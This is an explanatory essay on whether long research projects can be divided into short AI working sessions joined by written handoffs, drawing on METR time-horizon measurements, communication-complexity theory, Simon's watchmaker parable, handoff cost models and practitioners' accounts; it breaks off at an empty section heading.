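# Can multi-year research be split into short episodes, or does it need one continuous thinker?

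## What the question asks

A person or small group can work for years on a problem in mathematics, biology or machine learning before getting a result, and people disagree about what holds such work together. Some believe that a long project is mostly a series of short tasks, connected by notes, code, data and proofs that a capable newcomer can pick up. Others believe that it depends on an understanding that one mind builds slowly and never fully writes down. The disagreement now matters in practice because developers want AI systems to carry out long research projects, and these systems work in bounded sessions that begin with no memory of earlier ones unless a record comes with the task.

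### One project, described twice

A chemist might spend three years finding out why a promising battery material loses its capacity after a few hundred charges. At about 167 working hours a month, the project would take her roughly 6,000 hours.

One way to describe those hours is as a shared folder and some 375 tasks of two days each. One task is to read the earlier papers and summarise them. Another is to build a test rig and leave the drawings. Later tasks are to run forty cells until they fail, write a script that analyses the results, and add two explanations to the list of those ruled out. Every task starts from what is in the folder and adds to it. On this description, it hardly matters that the same chemist did them all, because 375 chemists working in succession would have reached the same answer, perhaps somewhat later.

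In another description of the same three years, the chemist notices a small kink in a few voltage curves in the fourth month, takes it for noise and doesn't record it. Over the next year and a half she handles several hundred cells and develops a feel for which ones will fail early, though she can't say how she knows. In the twenty-second month her favoured explanation proves wrong. She remembers the kink, connects it with the cells that had felt wrong to her, and finds the answer in an afternoon. The folder already held every measurement she needed, but a stranger could not have learned from it which ones to look at again.

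Both descriptions could be accurate. The dispute is about which of them captures what the project needed in order to succeed.

The *written state* of a project is everything about it that exists outside a mind, including notes, code, data, proofs, plans, and lists of failed attempts. An *episode* is one stretch of work by one worker, human or AI, who starts with only general knowledge and the written state, and leaves only written state behind. A *handoff* is the point where one episode ends and another worker takes over. *Reload time* is how long the new worker needs to learn enough of the project's state to make progress. *Tacit understanding* is knowledge of the project that its holder uses but has not written down, and perhaps cannot, like the chemist's feel for a bad cell.

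### Serial work, unbroken attention and a continuous thinker

The claim that research "takes years of sustained thought" can mean several things, and the arguments go wrong when people switch from one meaning to another.

It may mean that the work is *serial*, with each step needing the result of the one before. The chemist must wait for a cell to fail before analysing the failure. Serial order limits how much adding people can speed up a project, but one person can still hand the work to another between steps.

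"Continuous" may refer to unbroken attention. An interruption can make someone lose track of a long calculation, and some pieces of research probably do need an uninterrupted afternoon. But no project needs unbroken attention for three years. Scientists finish projects of that length even though they stop to sleep, teach, recover from illness and go on holiday.

Or it may mean a *continuous thinker*, one worker who retains what they learn throughout the project, even if they take breaks to rest. The chemist is a continuous thinker. After two weeks away, she may need a morning to remember where she left off, but she still has her feel for the cells.

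People already complete long research projects without unbroken attention, and both sides accept that much of the work must be done in sequence. They disagree about whether it needs one continuous thinker. Suppose a different chemist with the same general training had arrived every Monday and had only the folder to work from. Would the project still have succeeded, and how much harder would it have been?

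Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. People forget part of what they learned, departing workers usually talk to their replacements, and a laboratory whose students leave after a few years may keep the same supervisor for thirty. Evidence from human projects therefore often concerns partial continuity, and working out how much understanding left with a worker takes some care.

### Why it matters for AI

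An AI system is usually in a position much like the Monday chemist's. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context and no memory of what other copies did. Its *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so whatever an instance learns about a project exists only in that window. That knowledge is lost when the session ends, unless the instance wrote it down or developers later train it into the model.

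Developers work around this with *scaffolding*, software that divides up a task, stores notes and starts fresh instances. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built such a scaffold. In the April 2026 Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering), he judges that scaffolding becomes important once a task would naturally fill at least a third of the context window. Some systems also replace the older part of a full window with a summary and carry on. This is a handoff under the definitions above, even though the same program appears to keep running, because the later work can draw only on the summary and the saved files.

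If a chain of AI instances, each working for one episode, can carry a long research programme forward, then present AI designs would suffice as long as each episode is long enough. The *minimum useful horizon* is the shortest episode that would work. If long research needs one continuous thinker, that horizon may be close to the length of the whole programme, and AI systems would need either enormous context windows or some way to keep learning in their parameters as they work.

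### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time that people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which take people anything from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at them, 2,529 hours in all, and the researchers rated a task's length by the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For 21 of the tasks they had to rely on estimates.) Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

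p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is how long people take to complete a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

For o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, h was about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to figures from The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling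 time was about 3.6 months.

If the horizon kept doubling at that pace, it would grow from 40 hours to the chemist's 6,000 in just over two years, since that factor of 150 is a little over seven doublings. What would a three-year horizon mean?

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, addressed such readings in a note for METR nine months after the paper. He explains that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work independently. When an AI does solve a task, it is usually much faster than a person, so a model with a one-week horizon might finish a week's human work in a few hours. Another model might run for a week and achieve no more than a person could in a morning. The human labour an episode replaces is therefore a more useful unit than its running time for comparing episodes across humans and AI.

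Kwa is especially wary of horizons of months or years, because METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, whereas most jobs that take a person months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the whole project alone. Kwa sees no right answer as to which it means, because the tasks included no back-and-forth with a human.

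The numbers are also rough. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. Equal ratios of human time also don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating to three years relies on the part of the scale that has been tested least.

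The people METR timed knew the field but not the particular project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. How long a task takes therefore depends heavily on what the worker already knows, which bears directly on handoffs.

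That ratio does not carry over to long tasks, though. If a newcomer needs ten hours to learn a codebase, a one-hour repair takes them 11 hours, eleven times as long as it takes a maintainer, but a 100-hour extension takes 110 hours, only 10% longer. The time spent learning the code can therefore be a small part of a long task, provided that the newcomer can learn what the maintainers know by reading and running the code.

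The newest tests also cover work with no automatic check, which is closer to the part of research that the chemist's second description emphasises. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is evidence of weak judgement, but it does not show whether the remedy is longer continuous experience of a project or a better model.

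### A horizon for work that changes hands

The ordinary time horizon measures a task's length by timing one person who does all of it. This doesn't show whether the task needed one person. Greenblatt's post drew attention to this gap. He had seen AI systems get through software projects that would take people months or years, and he estimated that the models' horizon on such easily checked work was around 20 times their horizon on METR's suite. Perhaps the models could sustain years' worth of this kind of work, or perhaps the projects were easy to build in small pieces by workers who knew little about the whole.

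A commenter on the post proposed a way to distinguish these. If any number of people could work on the project, but each for only T hours, how large would T have to be for them to finish it? The commenter suspected that, for the software projects in question, T was far shorter than the time one person would need.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that total labour should not exceed about 100 times what the task would normally require. The *decomposed time horizon* of a project is then the shortest T such that a succession of people, each working on it for T hours, could complete it within that limit. In Greenblatt's version of the measure for AI systems, an AI with a decomposed time horizon of one week has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each get one week before someone replaces them.

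Without a cap, T shrinks to almost nothing for nearly any project, which makes the measure useless. If people can check the answer, an unlimited supply of them can try every candidate, one each, without understanding the problem. They could also carry out a long computer program by hand, each doing a few steps and passing on the sheet of paper, and so reproduce the output of any program that solves the problem. Workers with ten minutes each could then complete three years of chemistry, but only with more labour than any society could supply. The figure of 100 is a judgement call. It allows for a lot of waste but excludes blind search.

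Any comparison between AI and human effort needs such a choice. In a July review of ways to measure model ability, METR (2026) uses curves that relate spending to results. An agent scores s_A(x) after spending x, and a person scores s_H(x) after spending the same amount. The human equivalent of the agent's work is s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)), the amount a person would have to spend to reach the agent's score. If the agent's score keeps rising with its budget, so does its human equivalent, and a single figure means little without a stated budget. Greenblatt's own estimates assume that the AI may spend roughly what a human would cost for the same work.

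With a cap on total labour, arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies. Let L be the hours a continuous thinker would need, r the reload time in hours, and c the cap as a multiple of L. Each episode of T hours yields T − r hours of progress, so the project takes L/(T − r) episodes and L·T/(T − r) hours of labour. To keep that total within c·L, T must be at least r·c/(c − 1), which is about 1% more than r when c = 100 and twice r when c = 2. If the chemist's weekly replacements each need 24 hours to learn the folder, a 40-hour week leaves 16 for progress. The project then takes 375 people and 15,000 hours, which is 2.5 times L and far below Greenblatt's cap.

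This is the most favourable case for handoffs, since it assumes that reload time stays fixed and that successive workers lose nothing else, for example by repeating old mistakes or drifting from the original aim. But it shows that whether the research can be split depends almost entirely on r. People who see research as a chain of tasks must hold that r stays at hours or days however old the project gets. Those who think it needs one continuous thinker expect r to grow, because a newcomer has to rebuild through experience whatever the folder lacks. In the extreme case, rebuilding takes almost as long as the project has lasted so far, and no T much shorter than three years will work.

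If r stays small, the ordinary time horizon means much less beyond a certain point. A reader of Redwood Research's blog argued that at some T, a coordinating program should be able to cut a project of any length into T-hour pieces, so the system could do tasks far longer than T. Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, also wonders whether the time horizon concept starts to break down for work of several weeks.

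A value of T for people does not directly apply to AI, and Greenblatt gives one reason. He thinks that AI systems are already extremely good, compared with people, at taking in a complicated project state that is written down reasonably clearly, and that they may soon be unusually good at leaving notes for other instances. For the part of the chemist's knowledge that is in the folder, an AI's reload time could be minutes where a person's is days. The AI would still have to rediscover the kink she did not record and her feel for a failing cell.

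## Theory: how much a handoff must carry

How quickly a newcomer can take over depends partly on how much they have to learn. Nobody can measure that exactly for a research project, but computer scientists have worked it out for some simple tasks. Their results distinguish the number of steps that must happen in order from the amount of information one worker must pass to the next, which are easy to confuse.

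### A long chain can need only a short note

Suppose a table has a million numbered rows, each containing the number of another row. The task is to start at row 1, go to the row whose number it contains, and repeat this for a million steps. Each row has to be read to find out which one comes next. But a worker can stop after any step and pass on only the next row number and a count of the steps left, as long as the next worker has the table. Each of these numbers takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A thousand people could therefore do a thousand steps each without the handoff notes getting longer.

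Computer scientists call this pointer chasing. In *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) study a version in which two people, Alice and Bob, each hold half of the links, so the chain keeps crossing from one to the other. If they take turns announcing the next address, a chain of k steps through n addresses takes k messages and roughly k·log n bits in total. They prove that no other scheme can do much better, however many messages it allows. Using even one message fewer can greatly increase the total. With a million addresses and a ten-step chain, ten messages take about 200 bits in total, while nine need on the order of 100,000. Alice and Bob therefore have to go back and forth to keep the total small, but each handoff carries only about 20 bits.

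Other tasks involve no chain but still need a very long note. Suppose one worker reads the first half of a long list, and a second worker reads the other half and must determine whether any item appears in both, using only the first worker's note. If there are n possible items, the note needs at least n bits in the worst case, as Roughgarden (2015) shows in the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*.

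Counting the possible notes proves this. The first half could contain any of 2ⁿ sets of items. If every note is shorter than n bits, there are fewer than 2ⁿ possible notes, so two different sets must lead to the same note. Those sets differ in at least one item, say item 17. Suppose the second half of the list consists of item 17 alone. The right answer is "yes" for one set and "no" for the other, but the second worker sees the same note in both cases and must get one wrong. Tolerating errors hardly helps, because a note that makes the second worker right two-thirds of the time must still grow in proportion to n.

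This argument also gives a general way to measure a handoff. Two possible histories of a project so far belong in the same group if no later event could make their differences matter. The note has to identify the right group, so N groups require log₂ N bits. Pointer chasing has a million groups and needs 20 bits. If the workers only want to know whether the whole list contains an odd or even number of items, there are two groups, so one bit is enough for a list of any length. If they are looking for a shared item, every possible set is its own group.

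The *live state* of a project is the information about its past that could still affect what should happen next. It can stay small over a very long history. As Anchan and Sen (2026) recount in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Meyerson and colleagues had an AI system solve a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error, using a separate language model call for each move. The player moves discs between three pegs, and a puzzle of that length has 20 discs, so about 32 bits are enough to record where every disc is.

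### Reading the record again

In the list example, the second worker could not look at the first half. Members of a research project usually can look at earlier work, because it is in the folder, so a shorter note will do. But a shorter note means more reload time, because the worker has to read more. A lemma in *Permutation patterns in streams* (2025) implies that, if there are n possible items, someone who reads the whole list p times must still carry at least about n/(2p) bits in memory to find out whether the halves share an item. For a million possible items and ten complete readings, the minimum is still about 50,000 bits.

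This exchange can go surprisingly far. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can run in memory that grows only as √(t·log t). The proof cuts the computation into blocks of consecutive steps, which are much like episodes. Each block can use only a limited amount of the machine's tape, so it depends on only a limited part of what came before. In the simpler version of the proof, each block needs the results of at most five earlier ones.

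Similarly, a chemist who has a week can use only as much of the folder of old notes as she can read in that week. The hard part is knowing which pages to open. Williams avoids this problem in the simpler proof by first converting the machine into one whose pattern of reading and writing is fixed in advance. Research has no such fixed pattern, so a stranger with every voltage curve might never look at the one with the kink. The proof also saves memory by recomputing the same blocks many times, and in a long project that repetition would soon exceed any sensible cap on total labour.

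Language models can save memory in a related way, by erasing reasoning they no longer need. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small models to erase a stretch of reasoning once it had produced an answer and keep only the answer. They prove that a model working this way can carry out any computation with a context proportional to the memory the computation needs. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model keeps every step it writes, so the context grows with the number of steps. On a family of logic problems with ten variables, erasing reduced the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649.

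Yang and colleagues, however, made their training examples by running known algorithms, so they knew in advance which steps were safe to erase. The chemist who took the kink for noise in her fourth month didn't know it was already part of the live state, and nobody could have told her so for another year and a half.

### Simon's watchmakers

Live state stays small only if people can finish a piece of work and stop thinking about its internal details. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explains the advantage of such pieces with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each watch has about 1,000 parts, and both men have to put down their work whenever a customer phones. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units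 into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

Let p be the chance of a call while either man is adding a part, and let E(n) be the average number of steps it takes to complete an assembly of n parts. To finish, the watchmaker must first get n − 1 parts together and then take one more step, after which, with probability p, he has to begin again:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n)

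Since an assembly of no parts takes no steps, this works out to

E(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p

With a 1% chance of a call per part, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps for each watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each unit of ten and must make 111 units (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,200 steps. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times faster. Simon's estimate is 4,000 because his rougher method counts only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although nine out of ten attempts finish and take the full ten steps.

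The pieces don't have to be very small for this to work. If Hora built units of 100 parts, which is the average gap between phone calls, a watch would take about 1,740 steps, half as many again as with units of ten. If he built it in two halves of 500 parts, it would take about 30,000. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that has a roughly constant chance of making a ruinous mistake in each hour of work. It can manage pieces about as long as its typical run without such a mistake, but the work needed rises steeply for longer pieces.

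Simon also applies the parable to problem solving. He argues that in the search for a proof, a partial result that people can recognise as progress serves as a stable unit. He imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly should expect to need fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the expected number falls to about 500.

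The clicks also make the safe easy to hand over. A locksmith who has set four dials can write down the four numbers, and the next locksmith can start on the fifth. Without the clicks, she can pass on only a list of combinations that failed. A proved lemma or a program that passes its tests is a lot like a dial that has clicked. A partial explanation of why a battery fails may not be, if nobody can tell whether it is right until the full explanation makes a correct prediction. Some research produces plenty of intermediate results that are easy to store but offers no good way to tell whether they will help solve the problem.

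### Where the joints are

Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. His example is a well-insulated building. Fairly good insulating walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in a few hours but takes several days to even out between rooms. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it affects them only through its overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

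Suppose someone predicting the temperatures in a building with 100 rooms of 20 cubicles each has to hand the job to someone else. After a day, the handoff note must contain 100 numbers, one for each room. After only ten minutes, it must contain 2,000, because cubicles in the same room still differ in temperature. How much a handoff must carry therefore depends on when it happens, even within the same project. This suggests that a research episode should be long enough to complete one self-contained piece of work, which might be an experiment or the proof of a lemma. A project whose largest indivisible piece takes a month will be hard to run in week-long episodes, even if the rest of it divides easily.

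How much research is nearly decomposable? Simon says that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of imaginable systems but far from rare in nature. His explanation is that complex things that form from stable intermediate parts have had time to evolve, while most others have not. But he admits that complex systems without such a structure may also exist, and that people may mostly fail to notice or understand them. The same problem affects any argument from the history of science. Finished projects may look easy to divide partly because nobody finished the ones that were hard to divide.

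He also notices that an outline has room for the relations among its main headings and among the items under each one, but no natural place for a link between a detail under one heading and a detail under another. Such links tend to get lost, which matters a great deal for handoffs. The chemist's solution was a link between the kinked curves, which would be in the folder under the fourth month's measurements, and the cells that felt wrong, which would be somewhere in the second year's.

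### What each handoff costs

The earlier arithmetic on the chemist's weekly replacements counted only the time they spend reading in. A fuller cost model adds w hours of writing up to the reload time r in each episode of T hours. A project that needs W hours of real progress then takes a total labour of

W·T/(T − r − w)

For an invented project of 2,000 hours in which reading in and writing up take four hours together, the results are as follows.

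| Length of episode | Progress per episode | Episodes needed | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | none | never finishes | no limit |
| 5 hours | 1 hour | 2,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 500 | 4,000 hours |
| 40 hours | 36 hours | 56 | 2,222 hours |

An extra hour per episode matters a lot near the threshold and very little far above it. Lengthening episodes from four hours to five makes an impossible project possible, though wasteful. Replacing 40-hour episodes with a single 2,000-hour episode would save only about 10% of the labour.

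In this formula, longer episodes are always more efficient. That may not be true of language models, because their error rates often rise as their context fills up, which gives a fresh instance an advantage over one with a fuller context. Theorists disagree about how much this matters. Tran and Kiela, as described by Anchan and Sen, argue that a single agent that made perfect use of its whole history would do at least as well as any chain of agents with the same budget, because a summary can't contain more information about a problem than the history it came from.

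Anchan and Sen drop the assumption of perfect use. In their model, a step becomes more likely to fail as the context gets longer, and every handoff adds a fixed loss. In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction per step, and its error rate rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 19% on the hundredth. At those rates, a single agent would get through 100 transactions without an error about twice in 100,000 attempts. A chain of twenty agents doing five transactions each, with a 2% loss at each handoff, would succeed about 16% of the time.

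They then tested the model on a real ledger task. From separate measurements of the two kinds of loss, they predicted that handing over every five steps would start to help at a depth of ten transactions. Handoffs did help at all three depths they tried (20, 50 and 100), and the chain's success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. But a ledger has a small live state, so one would expect handoffs to work on this task.

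### When the record keeps growing

The table assumes that the two-hundredth worker can catch up on the project as quickly as the second. If reload time instead grows by one hour for every 100 hours of progress, and writing up takes one hour, then reading and writing eventually fill the whole episode and progress stops. This happens at 700 hours of progress with eight-hour episodes and at 3,900 hours with 40-hour episodes.

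Progress approaches the ceiling slowly. After 300 eight-hour episodes, the workers would have spent 2,400 hours and made about 666 hours of progress, and each new worker would add roughly 20 minutes. Week-long episodes would finish the 2,000-hour project in about 72 weeks of labour, but they would never finish the chemist's project, which needs 6,000 hours.

More generally, if reload time grows by g hours for each hour of progress, a project of W hours needs episodes longer than w + g·W. The chemist's project, with g at one hundredth, needs episodes longer than 61 hours. Episodes of 77 hours would complete it with about twice the labour of a continuous thinker. Since 77 hours is little more than 1% of the project, reload time can grow without limit and still not require one continuous thinker, provided it grows slowly enough.

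Scott Alexander illustrated this ceiling in a short story, *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex. An alchemist asks a visitor to imagine an art that takes a tenth as long to learn as it took to discover, and in which nobody can add anything until they have learned everything. People live for 70 years. The first master discovers 70 years' worth of knowledge and writes it down. The second spends seven years reading and has 63 left for research, bringing the total to 133. (The story gives the total after the third as 200, but the correct figure is about 190.) The total approaches 700 years but never reaches it. The hundredth alchemist has about a day for original work before he dies. In the cost model, T is 70 years, g is one tenth and w is zero.

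The visitor objects that architecture isn't like this, and the alchemist agrees. Architects can make discoveries without knowing the whole field, because one can study walls while another studies windows. The ceiling appears only if each worker has to know nearly everything that came before. When a project is nearly decomposable, someone working on one piece can skip most of the folder, and the reload time may hardly grow.

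Another of the alchemist's remedies is to employ editors. If an editor rewrites the record so that students can learn it in a twentieth of the time it took to discover, the ceiling doubles to 1,400 years. But editors can condense only what they understand, so they must learn the material first and face the same limit as everyone else. In a project with eight-hour episodes, an editor who arrives at 700 hours of progress needs seven hours to read the record and has one hour left to improve it. Editing would work much better early, or one section at a time if the sections make sense separately.

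Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested handoffs between AI agents in 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. A 300-character note can state all the rules of any one world, and an agent given such a note nearly always wins. Liu compared a single agent that played a world eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played once each and passed on a 300-character note. After eight games, the chain performed about as well as the single agent had after four. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what an agent gained from its full history.

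When each newcomer received the complete record of the earlier games, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did not cause the loss. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record of every earlier game, the stronger models recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the worlds where it was greatest, even though the next player still received only 300 characters. So it seems editors should go back to the raw record each time instead of summarising the last summary. This was easy in Liu's worlds because a record of eight short games fits into a context window, but the editor of a three-year project would have to choose what to reread.

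### Knowledge that no note contains

In the cost model, a worker who has made progress can always write it down if she has w hours to do so. Liu's results give one reason to doubt this assumption. Some rules became visible only over several games, so an agent that had played once hadn't worked them out and could not have written them down. Asking for evidence did not help much, nor did making the writer keep a structured list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. The record of each game contained clues, but no single player had seen enough of them to recognize them.

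Saving the raw record and having someone read all of it can fix that kind of loss. But recording would not preserve the chemist's feel for a cell that is about to fail if she can't say what she is responding to. The alchemist in Alexander's story gives a similar example. His visitor, a soldier, knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but is nowhere near as good a general. Caesar could look at a battlefield and see which lines were about to break. A student might pick up some of that skill by spending years at his side, but not by reading a book.

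A project may be able to do without the lost knowledge, or a newcomer may find another route to the same result. If the project does need it, the time spent rebuilding it adds to the reload time. In the extreme case, g is close to one and only a continuous thinker will do.

Most projects probably depend on both written knowledge and knowledge that comes only with practice. The shortest workable episode depends on whichever piece of necessary understanding takes longest to rebuild. Suppose the chemist's replacements could learn everything in the folder in a day, but also needed a feel for failing cells that takes 300 hours at the bench to develop. Forty-hour episodes would then be too short, even though nearly all of the project's knowledge was in writing. An average reload time, like those researchers have measured in workplaces, could easily hide this problem.

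## Arguments from people who have run long projects

The cost model doesn't specify how much of a project a newcomer must relearn, or how much of that anyone could have written down. People who have run long projects have views on both. Most draw on their experience in software, where teams have spent decades sharing work, keeping records and replacing staff. They offer recollections and judgements rather than measurements, but they describe in some detail what might be lost at a handoff.

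### Why longer work may divide more easily

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, argues for splitting in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She compares software tasks of several sizes.

A one-hour task, such as debugging a single failing test, can hardly be divided among people because the right next action depends on everything that came before it. If one person added a print statement, another read the error message and a third changed a line of code, each would need to understand the whole situation. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides badly. The programmer writing the rules needs to know how the graphics work, and the one handling the player's input ends up changing the main loop. One person making a hundred small decisions in a day will probably finish soonest.

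A month of work is easier to split up than a shorter task. One person can build a shop's checkout while another builds the panel that shows its stock, and a document explaining how the pieces fit together may be worth writing even for someone working alone. When work takes several person-years, teams nearly always can and should break it into milestones and share it out.

Cotra concludes that very few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long. Most software projects of many person-months seem to her like "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", just as a school test with a hundred sums is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. The one possible exception she mentions is a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

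If an extreme version of this is true, she argues, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size. Manager AIs would spend their week dividing up the current goal, other AIs would each do a piece, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent had to build up a long-term view of the whole project. A reader of Redwood Research's blog went further and tentatively guessed that most tasks could be cut into eight-hour pieces.

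The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar argument in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He defines a "t-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. He thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. He notes that some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take people much longer, but he believes people can almost always break these into subtasks that don't require the full context, even if it often helps.

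### Who makes the plan

Cotra doubts that her scheme would fully work, because even in projects that track their goals formally, it helps a lot if everyone has a feel for the bigger picture that the task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people without that feel could carry it out might take, say, two months. She still thinks the scheme might work surprisingly well for many software projects, because AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people and could document their work far more thoroughly than human teams do.

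The two months of planning, at 167 hours a month, would add about 333 hours to a 1,000-hour project. Any reasonable cap on labour allows for that, but an agent that can manage only 80 hours can't do a planning task that long, so someone would have to divide up the planning too.

Suppose that dividing any piece of work, including planning, takes a third as long as the work itself. The chemist's 6,000-hour project then needs 2,000 hours of planning. Dividing up that planning takes 667 hours, dividing up those 667 hours takes 222, and dividing up those 222 hours takes 74, which is short enough for an 80-hour agent. The total is about 9,000 hours, only 50% more than the project alone.

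Splitting a long project into short episodes works only if the planning can be split as easily as the work. One reader objected to Ngo's remark about Fermat's Last Theorem because in mathematics the hard part is often finding the right decomposition. The reader guessed that reasoning at the level of an average mathematics undergraduate, run at vastly superhuman speed, would probably produce a one-year artificial mathematician but not a fifty-year one. If so, the proof of a great theorem may look like a list of subtasks only after someone has found it.

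The objection doesn't show that a single thinker has to work out how to divide the project. But it is harder to recognise progress in a half-formed plan than in a half-finished program, so the plan is more like Simon's safe without the clicks that mark a correctly set dial.

Research plans also change as the work goes on. Ngo himself thinks writing down plans doesn't help much, because the best plans are often to try something, see what happens and try again. Two months of planning at the start would not settle what to do after a surprising result in the second year. Someone would have to notice that the result was surprising and that the plan should change.

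### Small lessons that add up

Steve Newman, one of the three programmers who built what became Google Docs, thinks such changes of plan grow out of the detailed work itself. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, on the blog Second Thoughts, he writes that besides the code, a subtask gives him a slightly better understanding of the problem. He may also find a handy way to test that kind of code or notice something about the data. Or he may get a small hint that will combine with 20 others from elsewhere in the project and eventually lead him to rethink his whole approach. None of this learning can take place if a separate agent does each subtask and loses its memory afterwards.

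Part of it would fit in a note, because a worker who finds a good way to test the code knows they have found it and can tell the next worker. The nudges are harder to pass on because each seems too slight to record. Suppose workers still wrote down four out of every five. Sixteen of the 20 would survive, which might be enough if the change of approach comes from their combined effect and someone reads them all together. But if it depends on one particular nudge, like the chemist's kink, there is a one in five chance that nobody recorded it.

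Newman compares two of his own projects. In 2005 he and two friends spent about four months, or one person-year of work, building the first version of Writely, which Google later bought and turned into Google Docs. He wrote the server that stored the documents, one friend made the toolbar, and the other built the web page that connected everything. Some of it was difficult, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it. But they could easily keep the whole system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they arose without worrying about long-term consequences.

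The other project was Scalyr, a company Newman founded in 2011. A team that grew to dozens of engineers spent ten years, or roughly 100 person-years, on a system that searched huge volumes of log data to find faults in web applications. It ran on thousands of servers, so fixing problems one at a time was hopeless. Engineers had to look over a month of operational problems, see a pattern, and find one safe change that would eliminate that category of problem. Newman says this took years of experience with that specific system.

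Midway through, Scalyr's largest customer left and the company had trouble winning new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing a lot of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. The engineers then spent several years building on it. Newman says he could never have done this in 2005, and he expects AI systems that have mastered one-year projects to struggle with larger ones too.

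However, Scalyr differed from the first version of Writely in more than how long it lasted. It also had many more people and a live service to keep running. Since the team grew to dozens, many of its engineers must have joined partway through and still become useful. Newman had also learned some of what he needed on large projects at Google, and an AI system could have that kind of general knowledge from its training. Handoffs would risk losing only what he learned about Scalyr itself while working there.

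A reader who does research on language models replied that AI research is different. In this reader's experience, the average project lasts three or four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. Exceptions such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1 took a little longer but were still easy to divide. The reader therefore thinks research at AI companies is unusually easy to automate compared with software engineering as a whole.

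Short projects don't remove the difficulty, though, because a research programme contains many of them and people carry what they learned from one to the next. Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, on how much the job now requires a person to keep in mind. Around the launch of ChatGPT, the later stages of training a model were two or three separate steps. They have since become many interconnected efforts that whole teams have to coordinate, and Lambert spends his time moving between problems and trying to predict the next obstacle.

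### A compiler that changed hands

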